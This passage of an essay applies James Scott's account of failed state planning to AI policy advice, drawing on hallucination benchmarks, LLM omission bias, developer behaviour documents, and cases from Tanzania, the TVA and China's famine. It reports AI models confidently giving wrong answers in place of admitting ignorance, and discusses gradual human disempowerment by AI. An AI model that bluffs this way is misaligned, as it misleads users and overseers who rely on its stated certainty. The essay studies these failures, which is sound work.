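Acting certain without knowing and preferring drastic action are two features of these cases that are fairly easy to look for in an AI system. The best current evidence on certainty comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test of factual recall, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

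The test separates ignorance from bluffing. A model that does not know an answer can admit it or guess. The firm takes all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and works out the share on which it gave a wrong answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The results from autumn 2026 vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Two Google models did far better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent, the lowest of any model.

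A more accurate model can still have this habit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that list, with 68 percent of questions right, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46. This means that out of every 100 questions, it got about 22 wrong and left only about 10 unanswered or partly answered. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 right and fewer than 5 wrong. About one in four of Fable 5.1's definite answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's.

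Some guessing is reasonable. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining to answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above half. A model that knew exactly how likely it was to be right could follow that rule and still be wrong fairly often. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing always raises the expected score. The firm's overall ranking of models gives accuracy twice the weight it gives to avoiding hallucination, so a developer who wants to rank higher still has more to gain from improving a model's knowledge than from getting it to decline when it doesn't know. This resembles the officials' incentives in Scott's account, although it doesn't explain why some companies' models guess so much less than others.

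Developers can reduce guessing quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The firm revised the test in October, so the later figure of 59 percent does not show that guessing increased. Overconfidence about facts evidently varies by model, so a supervisor needs the figure for the model in use.

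These questions have known answers, but policy recommendations mostly can't be checked against one. A supervisor can still score the predictions in a recommendation. If a model assigns an 80 percent probability to each of a hundred predictions about which tenants will still be housed in a year, about eighty should come true. A model that meets this standard is *calibrated*. Nobody can score moral judgments this way, and a model that expresses uncertainty about dates and dosages may still give dogmatic answers about fairness.

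### A bias toward doing nothing

The available evidence on moral dilemmas suggests that language models don't follow the high-modernist pattern. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better overall result, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than the people. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, a tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. A planner with this bias would have been less likely to move Brazil's capital from Rio to Brasília.

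A follow-up experiment makes the result look less like prudence. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. Such a model might say no when asked whether to report a colleague, and no again when asked whether to keep quiet. A person who had weighed the two options would give the same advice either way. The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. They then compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably come from that training.

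The study used models from 2024, which are now several generations old. If chatbot training produced the bias, later training could have weakened or reversed it. The dilemmas also offered two ready-made choices, usually to one person with a problem. An official who asks for a plan to end homelessness in a city has already ruled out doing nothing. A model that would advise a worried employee to stay quiet might still produce a sweeping plan on request. To test for high modernism directly, researchers could ask for policies and record how often the responses proposed a small trial, kept an existing arrangement or cited a lack of knowledge about the place.

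Inaction can also be a confident mistake. In the Los Angeles case, leaving the present system alone means caseworkers keep choosing and some people in danger stay on the street. A supervisor who took every cautious answer as a sign of good judgment would miss this mistake.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to approach moral questions with the humility it would bring to open factual questions, and to spread its confidence across competing ethical views. Claude may reach unusual conclusions in discussion, but it should keep a very strong default toward conventional behavior. If its conclusions seriously conflict with basic values that most people share, it should suspect its reasoning. When it objects to a task, it should raise concerns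 or decline rather than take drastic action alone. It should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

The planners in Scott's book, some of whom talked themselves into great cruelty, would have benefited from being suspicious of clever arguments against basic decency. Such suspicion could also slow down a sound moral correction when a widely shared value is mistaken. This danger is smaller than it seems, because many reformers, including the opponents of slavery, appealed to basic values that their societies already professed but failed to apply.

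The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec starts from faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, under human oversight and within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want. The spec's five main values also include minimizing harm and respecting human agency. This should discourage a model from imposing a scheme of its own, but it offers less protection when the person giving the instructions is enthusiastic about a sweeping scheme.

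Most of the restraint in both documents applies to a model's own actions. A recommendation is closer to discussion, where Anthropic deliberately leaves Claude more freedom. That freedom is valuable because a model must be able to question accepted practice in order to correct it. But a model can also propose a drastic plan that it would not carry out itself, and an agency can then act on it.

An instruction to be humble shows what a developer wants, but training may not produce humility. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be calibrated and to admit when it does not know something. Nine months after Anthropic published the constitution, Claude Opus 5.5 still guessed on half of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The rate might have been higher without the instruction, but nobody could have learned the rate by reading the constitution.

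Humble language is poor evidence for a similar reason, even when a model hasn't been trained to look cautious. A phrase such as "this is uncertain" helps a reader only if the model uses it more often when its claims are likely to be wrong. Suppose a housing agency checks 200 of a model's factual claims, half of them hedged. Caseworkers can use the hedges to decide which claims to check if 40 of the hedged claims and 10 of the plain ones turn out to be false, but not if 25 are false in each group.

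## What coercive power adds: forced villages in Tanzania

Confident planners do limited harm while people are free to ignore their plans. Tanzania's government spent about six years mostly inviting rural people to move into planned villages, then about three years forcing them to move. The president, many of the officials and the basic idea stayed the same, so comparing the two periods comes unusually close to isolating what force adds to a bad plan.

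### From invitation to order

At independence in 1961, an estimated 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Julius Nyerere, the country's first leader, thought the state could not bring them schools, clinics, clean water or tractors unless they lived closer together. He also wanted them to farm partly in common, so that a class of rich farmers would not end up employing everyone else. He called the idea *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood" in Swahili, and made it national policy in 1967.

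Nyerere said at first that socialist villages could not be created by compulsion. He said a few families would move their houses together and open a common plot, and their success would attract others. But as Scott points out, Nyerere immediately added that the government might sometimes have to make farmers grow a particular crop until they saw the benefit.

The villages that came closest to his ideal belonged to the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of fifteen communal settlements that young party members had begun forming in the remote southwest in 1960. *Sovereignty, Socialism and Development in Postcolonial Tanzania* (Burton 2016) reviews a book on the period by the political scientist Leander Schneider, who describes them as democratic villages that needed little outside money and quickly raised living standards. Scott is less sure that they supported themselves financially, because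 they attracted so much patronage. When the government told every family there to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers judged the crop unprofitable and protested. The ruling party, TANU, shut the association down at the end of the 1960s and took over its work.

Few people elsewhere accepted the invitation. Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, cites a 1969 count of 476 ujamaa villages on the mainland, 333 of them in the Mtwara region. Officials began to push harder. In 1970 Nyerere decided that everyone in Dodoma, a dry region that had just had a famine, should move into villages within fourteen months. Officials there implied that only villagers would get famine relief, and planning teams had one day to plan each village.

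In December 1973 Nyerere made village life compulsory across the country in a campaign called Operation Planned Villages. Officials chose the sites and told people when they would leave, and the army and militia supplied trucks. If a family refused to take down its house, the authorities tore it down, and they burned many houses so that the owners could not go back. Some prosperous districts near Lake Victoria and Mount Kilimanjaro largely escaped the campaign. Farmers there already lived close together and grew export crops that the state needed, and Scott notes that people from those districts held a large share of government jobs.

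### What the totals counted

Nyerere reported that 2,028,164 people were living in villages in 1973, about 9.1 million in June 1975 and later about 13,065,000. He concluded that some 70 percent of Tanzanians had moved in about three years, which was almost certainly too high. The increase of 11 million is about 70 percent of the population at the time, so he seems to have assumed that everyone newly recorded in a village had moved there.

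Many people had not moved. Briggs (1979), in *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania*, reports that officials in the Rufiji delta created villages by drawing boundaries around people who stayed where they were. Lal found that officials in Mtwara had sometimes just registered old settlements under the new name. The archives Schneider used also record officials setting up sham villages to keep up appearances. Most people who did move went no more than eight kilometers.

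The totals grew so fast partly because regions competed. One official said he dropped a plan to move people selectively after he heard that another region had nearly finished and that party leaders were praising the fast regions. A roadside site with a few pegs in the ground and no water supply added as much to his total as a working village. Nyerere followed the campaign largely through these figures. When he learned how much force his officials had used, he criticized them, but he called it absurd to treat such cases as typical and let the campaign continue.

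### The harvests

Officials liked sites along main roads because they were easy to reach and supervise. About 60 percent of the new villages stood on semiarid land that could not support permanent farming. Some families lost riverside fields that had depended on yearly floods. Others lived too far from their crops to guard them against pests. Crowding people and cattle together encouraged cholera and livestock disease.

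Tanzania had to import large amounts of food from 1973 through 1975. Martin Meredith's *The Fate of Africa*, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Tanzania's Economic Breakdown, 1970s* (2008), puts the cereal deficit between 1974 and 1977 at more than 1 million tons. Meredith thinks that villagization nearly led to catastrophe and that loans and more than 200,000 tons of food aid rescued the government in 1975.

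It is hard to say how much of the shortage villagization caused. The Citizen's *Tanzania in the 1970s* describes a severe drought in 1973 and 1974, and quotes a *New York Times* report from the period that blamed drought and upheaval in the world economy. Oil prices had also risen steeply from late 1973, which left less foreign currency for food. Neither the forced moves nor the drought alone fits the dates. Heavy imports began in 1973, but the national order came only that December, and the deficit lasted until 1977. A fair test would compare harvests in equally dry districts that moved many people and few.

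### Why the government turned to force

Scott grants that haste and authoritarian habits made the campaign crueler, but he puts more weight on the state's lack of information. Even with more time and skill, he argues, the state could not have learned enough to make the plan work. Farmers and herders had fitted their plots, crops and seasonal movements to thousands of different local conditions. Planners replaced these arrangements with their idea of a proper village, with houses in straight lines and a single crop in each field. Colonial officials had shared this idea before Nyerere's government took it up, and a 1961 World Bank report had already suggested that the government consider coercive measures where incentives and persuasion failed.

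This explains why the villages worked badly, but not why Nyerere, who had rejected compulsion, came to order it. Schneider doubts earlier writers' explanation that a ruling class wanted to extract more from the peasants, because Nyerere's own rules forbade officials to have second incomes or rent out houses. He points instead to what he calls officials' "developmentalist authority", their belief that modern knowledge entitled them to direct people who lacked it. Nyerere encouraged this belief. According to the summary of the book in Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy*, Nyerere first wanted development to come from peasants' free decisions and later blamed their ignorance when they decided against his villages. Schneider also found that the village plans were mostly useless as plans, but that drawing them up helped officials see themselves as the rational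 party.

Schneider's account is compatible with Scott's. In an endorsement on AbeBooks, Scott ranks Schneider's book above every other study of villagization. Burton thinks Schneider underestimates a more practical motive for using force. The government had abolished taxes on rural households, and it would not reward farmers with higher crop prices because that would have increased inequality. Its officials therefore had few ways to influence small farmers before 1974, and force partly made up for this. So a coercive campaign is not always the work of a strong state.

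Lal objects to explanations that blame the failure on something common to all modern states pursuing development. In her view, these explanations reduce ujamaa to a copy of Western planning and leave out its own ideas, some of which came from Maoist China and some from an idealized African family. They also leave out what villagers experienced. In 2008, she and an assistant interviewed elderly people in three Mtwara villages. Some remembered officials forcing them to move, while others had volunteered because they hoped for schools and water. Several women liked having neighbors close enough to help if a thief came. One man said the only help his village received was fertilizer, which nobody there knew how to use.

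Lal's interviews rely on memories more than thirty years old, which may be unreliable, especially since she thinks later cuts in public services made some people nostalgic. They also cover only three villages, too few to represent the country. But they do show that one national policy could produce very different results depending on who carried it out and how far people had to move. Scott describes a single plan imposed from above, which makes this variation hard to see.

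Nyerere may also have misjudged what people valued. He justified ujamaa as a return to traditional African life, in which communities shared land and food. Spalding (1996), in *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa*, argues that many precolonial communities were fairly individualist. Families made most of their own decisions, and a family that disliked its neighbors or its chief could usually clear land somewhere else. She is generalizing about well over a hundred ethnic groups, so there must be many exceptions. If she is broadly right, the campaign appealed to a tradition that many people did not have, and it took away the freedom to leave, which had protected people from bad leaders.

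### What the villages left behind

The economist Philip Osafo-Kwaako estimated the long-run effects in his 2012 doctoral thesis. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2024), which he coauthored, summarizes his findings: living in a previously villagized area was associated with more schooling and public goods, but lower consumption. On these estimates, the state delivered part of what Nyerere had promised, but people were still materially worse off.

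Both results could have other explanations. Officials spared several of the richest districts, so villagized areas may have been poorer to begin with. Schooling also expanded everywhere in the same years. According to *What is the Point of Schooling Tanzania* (2023), the government deliberately rationed primary school places until 1974. It then committed to primary schooling for all. A World Bank review lists that commitment with villagization among the hurried, centralized programs of the period. Compact villages may have made it easier to build schools within everyone's reach, but Tanzania might have built many of those schools without villagization.

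Carlitz and colleagues studied how villagization affected national identity and political attitudes. Primary schools in the new villages taught lessons about the nation and the ruling party's ideas. Using surveys from 2005 and 2008, they compared people who had been of primary-school age during the campaign with people slightly too old or too young, in districts with more and less villagization. Where villagization was one standard deviation higher, the school-age group identified more strongly with Tanzania over their ethnic group, by 0.23 standard deviations. Men in that group were also about 6 percentage points more likely to marry outside their ethnic group. But the school-age group was more accepting of one-party rule and less insistent on democratic accountability, and its trust in other ethnic groups hardly changed.

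People will disagree about whether national unity was worth that harm, so judging villagization's results, like judging its aims, depends on one's values. The findings are also a reason not to judge such a scheme by whether people later approve of it. If a program teaches children to respect the government that runs it, their respect thirty years later is weak evidence that the program was good for them.

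The villages also gave Tanzania a form of local democracy. *Village land politics and the legacy of ujamaa* (Greco, 2016) describes village assemblies that include every adult resident, can veto decisions, and have given people a place to oppose land deals. The central government can still overrule them, and it once threatened to abolish a village and move everyone out after residents protested against the sale of a state farm. In some regions, people had lost land without compensation during villagization, and disputes over it were still surfacing in the 1980s.

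### The Tennessee Valley Authority

A democracy can also attempt a high-modernist scheme. In 1933 the US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to remake a poor river basin across seven southern states. The TVA built dams to control floods and generate cheap electricity, made fertilizer, replanted forests and tried to modernize farming. Scott wrote a chapter on the TVA but cut it to keep his book to a reasonable length, and it became the essay *High Modernist Social Engineering* (2006).

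The TVA used force too. It used its legal powers to take land for reservoirs and moved roughly 15,000 families. It paid landowners, but many tenants owned nothing it had to pay for. Its model town, Norris, excluded Black families. The main difference from Tanzania was that organized opponents could make the agency bargain or prevent similar agencies from being created elsewhere. Private power companies fought it in court, though they lost the main cases. Congress rejected President Franklin Roosevelt's plan for similar authorities in other river basins.

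When planners bargain with powerful local groups, they can neglect people who have no power. The sociologist Philip Selznick showed in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) that the TVA won local support by handing much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their political allies, who mostly served better-off farmers.

Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti's *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014) measured the TVA's economic results by comparing the valley with the regions of proposed authorities that Congress never approved. The TVA raised farm employment at first, but the gain disappeared after the federal subsidies ended. Manufacturing jobs kept growing long after that, and because they paid better than farm work, incomes in the region rose. The direct investments brought the country benefits greater than their cost, but the further gains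 from factories clustering in the valley came at the expense of other regions.

These results fit Scott's view that elections and courts make a high-modernist scheme milder, and perhaps even useful. They can't prove it, because the United States was also far richer than Tanzania and a dam depends less on local habits than a farm does. The estimates also leave out what the displaced families lost.

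### Is authoritarian power the real cause?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and progress, thinks Scott's list of conditions obscures the one that matters, authoritarianism. He compares it to a list of wildfire causes that puts a determined arsonist alongside dry brush and wind. He thinks the book should have criticized authoritarianism above all, and that legibility and high modernism deserve much less of the blame.

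Tanzania's experience gives Scott considerable support. During the 1960s the government started scores of settlement schemes, most of which failed, and it closed them or let them die out. Awaaz Magazine's *The Evolution of Rural Policies in Tanzania* reports that farming advisers often gave technically unsound advice and that peasants mostly ignored them. In 1972 a government reorganization greatly increased these advisers' power to use force. Their bad advice, common for years, could not do much damage until farmers could no longer refuse it.

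Ethiopia's military government, which had sent officials to study the Tanzanian villages, also forced people into villages, but with much more violence. By March 1986, about a year after full-scale villagization began, it claimed to have put 4.6 million people into 4,500 villages. It moved many people great distances, to land they did not know how to farm. Scott says that its rural policy killed hundreds of thousands of farmers. But Ethiopia also had a severe drought and was fighting rebels, so greater coercion only partly explains why it fared worse than Tanzania.

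Crawford's comparison is less useful for explaining why the plans failed. Just after the Second World War, the colonial authorities and a large British company set out to clear 3 million acres of Tanganyika for peanuts. They allowed nine weeks to inspect the land, much of it from the air, and ran no trials. The soil set hard in the dry season, the rains were irregular and the machinery did not suit the ground. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the area and harvested fewer peanuts than they had planted. The scheme deliberately bypassed African farmers, so it did not need to coerce them. Ignorance and blind faith in machines were enough to ruin it, though its losses were mostly financial.

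The peanut farm and the planned villages fit Scott's distinction between why a plan fails and how much harm it does. Nyerere could not have learned from a critique of authoritarianism alone that his villages were on the wrong soil. He also did not intend the harm they caused.

### A wider range of outcomes

If power only enlarges a plan's effects, it should enlarge successes too, and some authoritarian reforms have worked well. The economist Raaj Sah made a related argument in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991). When many people decide separately, their mistakes partly cancel out, but when a few people decide for everyone, nothing offsets their mistakes. More centralized societies should therefore have more variable results, both good and bad.

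A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each of n districts has a probability p of choosing a good farming plan, and let ρ be the correlation between any two districts' choices, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). The share of districts with a good plan then has

average = p

variance = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

If 100 districts choose independently and each has a 60 percent chance of choosing a good plan, the number with a good plan will nearly always lie between 50 and 70, because the standard deviation is about 5. If a capital with the same 60 percent chance chooses for all of them, either all 100 get a good plan or none does. The average is 60 in both cases. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 between the districts' choices raises the standard deviation to about 27.

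Data on economic growth roughly fit Sah's idea. In *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (2002), Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found that growth varied more in autocracies than in democracies, both between countries and over time within a country. Autocracies also tend to be poorer and to depend more on a few exports, which could produce the same pattern. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested cause and effect more directly in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by looking at leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. Growth tended to change after an autocrat's death, but there was little sign of this in democracies.

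Wider variation still does harm, because failures that happen together do more damage than the same number spread out. If 40 of 100 districts have a bad harvest, the other 60 can sell them grain. But if all 100 do, the country needs foreign aid, as Tanzania did in 1975, or people starve, as they did in much of China after the Great Leap Forward.

Force can also make the average result worse. Farmers who are free to refuse will presumably refuse bad plans more often than good ones, so the plans they accept will be better on average than the plans officials propose, even though they will wrongly reject some good ones. Compulsion removes this filter, and it does harm even when the plan is sound. A family whose house is burned down by the police has been harmed, however good the soil is at the new site. Scott adds that Tanzania's campaign left behind a demoralized and uncooperative peasantry,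 whose cooperation any later plan would need.

### How a recommendation gains force

An AI system that only recommends is in the same position as Tanzania's farming advisers before 1972. Scott's condition of authoritarian power can therefore apply only to the arrangements in which the system is used, which can give its recommendations force in at least three ways.

One is that an official adopts it. In the Los Angeles example, the model's advice to end caseworkers' discretion would have no effect until the housing agency made it a rule. The agency's head could refuse, and would have to answer for the decision. But Schneider's finding about useless village plans suggests that an official who already wants to end discretion can use the recommendation as proof that experts agree, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Officials who are competing to look modern or efficient, as Tanzania's regions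 competed over their totals, have even less reason to examine it.

The second is automatic execution, in which software carries out a recommendation without anyone approving the individual case. The agency might let a program rank the applicants and also assign the apartments. The program would then apply even a foolish instruction every time, where a caseworker could have quietly skipped it. Resistance of this kind helped protect people in Tanzania. Village leaders avoided fining neighbors who neglected the communal fields, and people slipped away, traded illegally or did as little work as they could. Scott says villagization was far less destructive in practice than in theory because of this resistance, the state's weakness and its unwillingness to use Stalin's methods.

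Automation also removes some dangers. A program does not burn a house out of anger or exaggerate its totals to win promotion. An agency can switch it off immediately if somebody notices the problem and has the authority to act, but that does not provide an apartment to a family that was wrongly denied one.

The third way needs no coercion. Suppose 100 cities consult the same model about housing and each freely follows its advice. Their choices are highly correlated, so the formula above gives nearly the same result as for a single national authority. If the model is wrong about what keeps people housed, most of the cities will be wrong together. Each city can still refuse the advice and may think it is making its own decision. This is the closest parallel between AI advice and Scott's centralized state, and a supervisor who looked only for coercion would miss it.

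Using different models helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions had known answers and the models are now old, so the figure may not hold for moral advice, where shared training methods could make models either more or less alike.

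Cities also give a model different information, so a good model would advise Los Angeles and a small town differently. That lowers the correlation only if the model uses the local details correctly. Staggered adoption is a more dependable protection. If ten cities try a recommendation first, the other ninety can see what happens before they decide. Tanzania's regions gave up that chance when they raced one another to finish.

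## How weakened opposition removes warnings and vetoes

Scott's fourth condition, a civil society too weak to resist, removes two protections. Organized opponents can effectively veto a plan by blocking it or forcing planners to change it, and they can warn everyone that it is failing. A city that waits to see how a plan works elsewhere learns something only if the people living under it can report that it is going badly. Some opponents provide only one of these protections. A newspaper may expose a failure that it has no power to stop, while a landowner with good lawyers may stop a project without revealing anything about its merits.

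Scott describes three barriers to high modernism in liberal democracies. Many people believe that parts of life are none of the state's business, and planners either share that belief or fear the public anger they would cause by ignoring it. A private economy is also too complicated for officials to manage in detail. Scott considers working representative institutions by far the most important barrier, since a government that ignores local opinion can lose the next election.

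War weakens these barriers even in democracies. Britain and the United States ran much of their economies by administrative order during the world wars, and critics of a war effort can easily look disloyal. A revolution defeats the old ruling groups and gives the new rulers, at least at first, a popular mandate to remake society. Colonial subjects usually could not vote out the officials who governed them. Scott adds that upheaval can make people more receptive to a new order, so when complaints are few, officials in the capital have difficulty telling whether people are hopeful or afraid.

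When open criticism is dangerous, people often resist in secret, for instance by hiding grain or understating a harvest. This can protect them, as it did many Tanzanian villagers, but it also gives the government false information. In China, such concealment gave leaders a reason to dismiss true reports of hunger.

### The Chinese famine

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside. The government had silenced many of its critics before the famine began. In 1957, it invited criticism of the Communist Party, then turned on its critics and labeled roughly half a million of them "rightists". According to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), the purge also removed statisticians and demographers who could have helped estimate the 1959 harvest. The small committee that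 made nearly all decisions about grain had met twice a week, but Mao Zedong cut its meetings to six a year.

One warning did reach the party's leaders in July 1959, when the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, told a party meeting at Lushan that the Great Leap was going badly. He is the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. Many of his colleagues did not believe him, or thought that any shortage came from lax enforcement of collective farming. Mao removed him as defense minister. That autumn the harvest in the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied fell from 142 million to 123 million tons, and the government raised its share of the harvest from 19 to 24 percent. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, and the government began a systematic response only that summer.

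The economist Amartya Sen thought a free press and elections would have prevented this. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Rulers do not go hungry, so they need another reason to find out about hunger and act on it. Newspapers publicize it, and elections make it dangerous to ignore. Sen's explanation therefore depends on opposition providing both warnings and a check on rulers.

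Good evidence from India supports Sen's argument. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared Indian states between 1958 and 1992 and found that when food production fell, states with higher newspaper circulation distributed more public food. But elected governments have also let serious food crises develop, as in Malawi in 2002. Sen himself pointed out a larger limit. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine did. Reporters and opposition politicians can turn a sudden disaster into a scandal much more easily than they can chronic malnutrition.

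### Why the most productive regions starved

Meng and colleagues start from a puzzle that a lack of newspapers does not explain, which is that many people starved even though the countryside had enough food. After the government took its grain in 1959, rural areas still had an average of about 2,330 calories per person per day. That was nearly three times what they estimate people needed to stay alive, and more than enough for heavy labor. The death toll could be so high only if the remaining food was very unevenly distributed. Death rates were also higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, but only in the famine years.

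They blame the way the government set food quotas. It fixed each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old. It took a larger share from productive regions and did not lower the quota when the harvest failed. In their example, a city and two farming regions each need 100 tons of food. In one year out of five, both harvests fall by a fifth. The government sets quotas that would give all three places the same amount of food on average.

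| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 |
| Government's quota in every year | 106 | 29 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 |

In a bad year the two regions together keep 201 tons, just enough for both. But Region A, the better farming region, goes hungry because its harvest falls by more tons than the other region's while its quota stays the same. Nobody in the example lies or wishes anyone harm.

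Meng and colleagues estimated how much rigid quotas contributed to the famine. For each province, they used older figures to estimate the harvest that the government would have expected, and compared it with what the province probably grew. Because officials had falsified the harvest reports, they estimated the actual harvest from weather, land and population. Between 1954 and 1964, deaths rose when the actual harvest fell short of the expected one. On this basis, they attribute 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths to rigid quotas. They call this calculation rough, and it leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes. Kung and Chen, whose work they cite, attribute about 16 percent to the political radicalism of provincial leaders.

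Sen's explanation overlaps with the quota explanation more than it conflicts with it. The quotas explain why a smaller harvest led to mass death, and why the deaths occurred where they did. Sen explains why leaders could ignore Peng and why relief took so long. Meng and colleagues could not separate the effects of taking too much grain and sending it back too late, so Sen's explanation also accounts for some of their 32 to 43 percent.

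The quota was rigid partly because Beijing lacked trustworthy information. China had too few officials and poor roads, and local leaders understated harvests to keep grain and overstated them to win promotion. A fixed quota gave local leaders less reason to lie, because their latest report could not change it. Independent newspapers might have given Beijing figures from people with neither motive, and made a flexible quota safer.

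Peng's case suggests that information alone would not have been enough, though a single minister is easier to dismiss than a hundred newspapers. Months before the worst deaths, he warned people who could have acted, but none of them was required to act. A supervisor who sets up a channel for complaints about an AI system should therefore also ask who must respond to them and by when.

China later avoided famine without a free press. The government's share of the harvest fell from nearly 30 percent at its peak to about 10 percent by 1965. Food production per person dropped by 5 to 10 percent several more times without a famine, though it never again dropped by 15 percent, as it had in 1959. By taking less, the government left people enough to survive its mistakes. An agency that may not hear about failures can similarly limit the harm they do, for example by keeping some apartments out of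 a new allocation system.

### Civil liberties and World Bank projects

Famines are too extreme to be good evidence about ordinary public works. The best-known evidence on those is a 1997 article by Isham, Kaufmann and Pritchett, *Civil liberties, democracy, and the performance of government projects*. They compared the economic rate of return of World Bank-financed government investment projects in many countries with how free each country's citizens were to speak, organize and publish.

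The economic rate of return is the discount rate r at which a project's benefits B and costs C, added up over all its years t, cancel out:

Σ (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t = 0

Isham and colleagues found that, after they allowed for other influences, project returns were 8 to 22 percentage points higher in the countries with the strongest civil liberties than in those with the weakest. A dam that costs $100 million and yields $10 million of benefits every year indefinitely has a return of 10 percent. Adding 8 percentage points would raise its benefits to $18 million a year.

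The difference remained when they took the level of democracy into account, which suggests that the freedom to complain between elections matters in itself. Based on their analysis of civil strife, they also suggest that citizens who can protest get better projects from their governments. These findings are consistent with opposition supplying both warnings and vetoes, although the study cannot show which has the larger effect.

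It also cannot prove that liberty caused the higher returns. Countries with strong civil liberties tend to have better courts and more honest officials, and statistical controls cannot fully account for these differences. Reverse causation is less of a worry, since a single irrigation scheme rarely changes how free a country is. Evaluators can count only recorded harms, and people in closed countries have less chance to report them. Returns in those countries may therefore be overstated, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

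### Rules that nobody can disobey

AI could weaken opposition without a war or revolution. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) examines the software through which people now deal with one another, such as social networks, online markets and chatbots. People can break a law if they risk the penalty, but software that carries an interaction can leave them no way to refuse unless its designers provide one. Meta, for example, could have forbidden users of its virtual world to grope one another's avatars, but instead it made the software keep the avatars apart.

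Making disobedience impossible enforces bad rules as well as good ones. When people break a law they hate, the government finds out how much they hate it. Designers who make disobedience impossible never get that information. Laws also work best when people obey them willingly, so governments usually have to publicize a major change and give people time to adjust. A platform's owner can change the rules for billions of people without announcing the change or relying on anyone's willingness to obey.

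Lazar's argument excludes systems that only inform an official's decision, such as the models that some judges consult about bail. It therefore does not cover a model that only advises the Los Angeles housing agency. It applies once the agency lets software take the applications and assign the apartments. Applicants then cannot dispute the reasons for a decision, because the software gives no reasons and the form has no space for objections. People who depend on public benefits also rarely have the money or organization to fight back.

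Lazar does not want to abolish this kind of power, and sees an advantage in the fact that a company or agency controls its software, because critics know whom to hold responsible and whom to ask for a change. Reformers struggle to find someone who can change a custom or a language, since nobody in particular controls it. The housing agency, by contrast, could make refusal possible again by letting an applicant's appeal suspend a decision until a caseworker has read the appeal.

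### When institutions need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower way for people to lose their influence. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to listen to people, even if no AI system ever disobeys an instruction. People may then find it harder to regain influence through votes or regulation, because whoever controls the AI economy can use its wealth to shape politics.

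They compare this future with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens. The evidence for that comparison is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that growing dependence on oil made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also keep a great deal of influence in many democracies because they vote, even though few employers need them.

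China's famine raises a different difficulty for the theory. About 80 percent of the population worked in agriculture, and the state depended completely on what they grew. It meant to leave them enough food to keep working. Their labor still gave them almost no protection, because they could not organize to withhold it, leave their villages or sell their grain to anyone else. Being needed protects people only if they are free to refuse. The theory is therefore most worrying where people have work but weak political rights, since their usefulness may be the only reason anyone still has to listen to them.

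### Refusal by soldiers, officials and models

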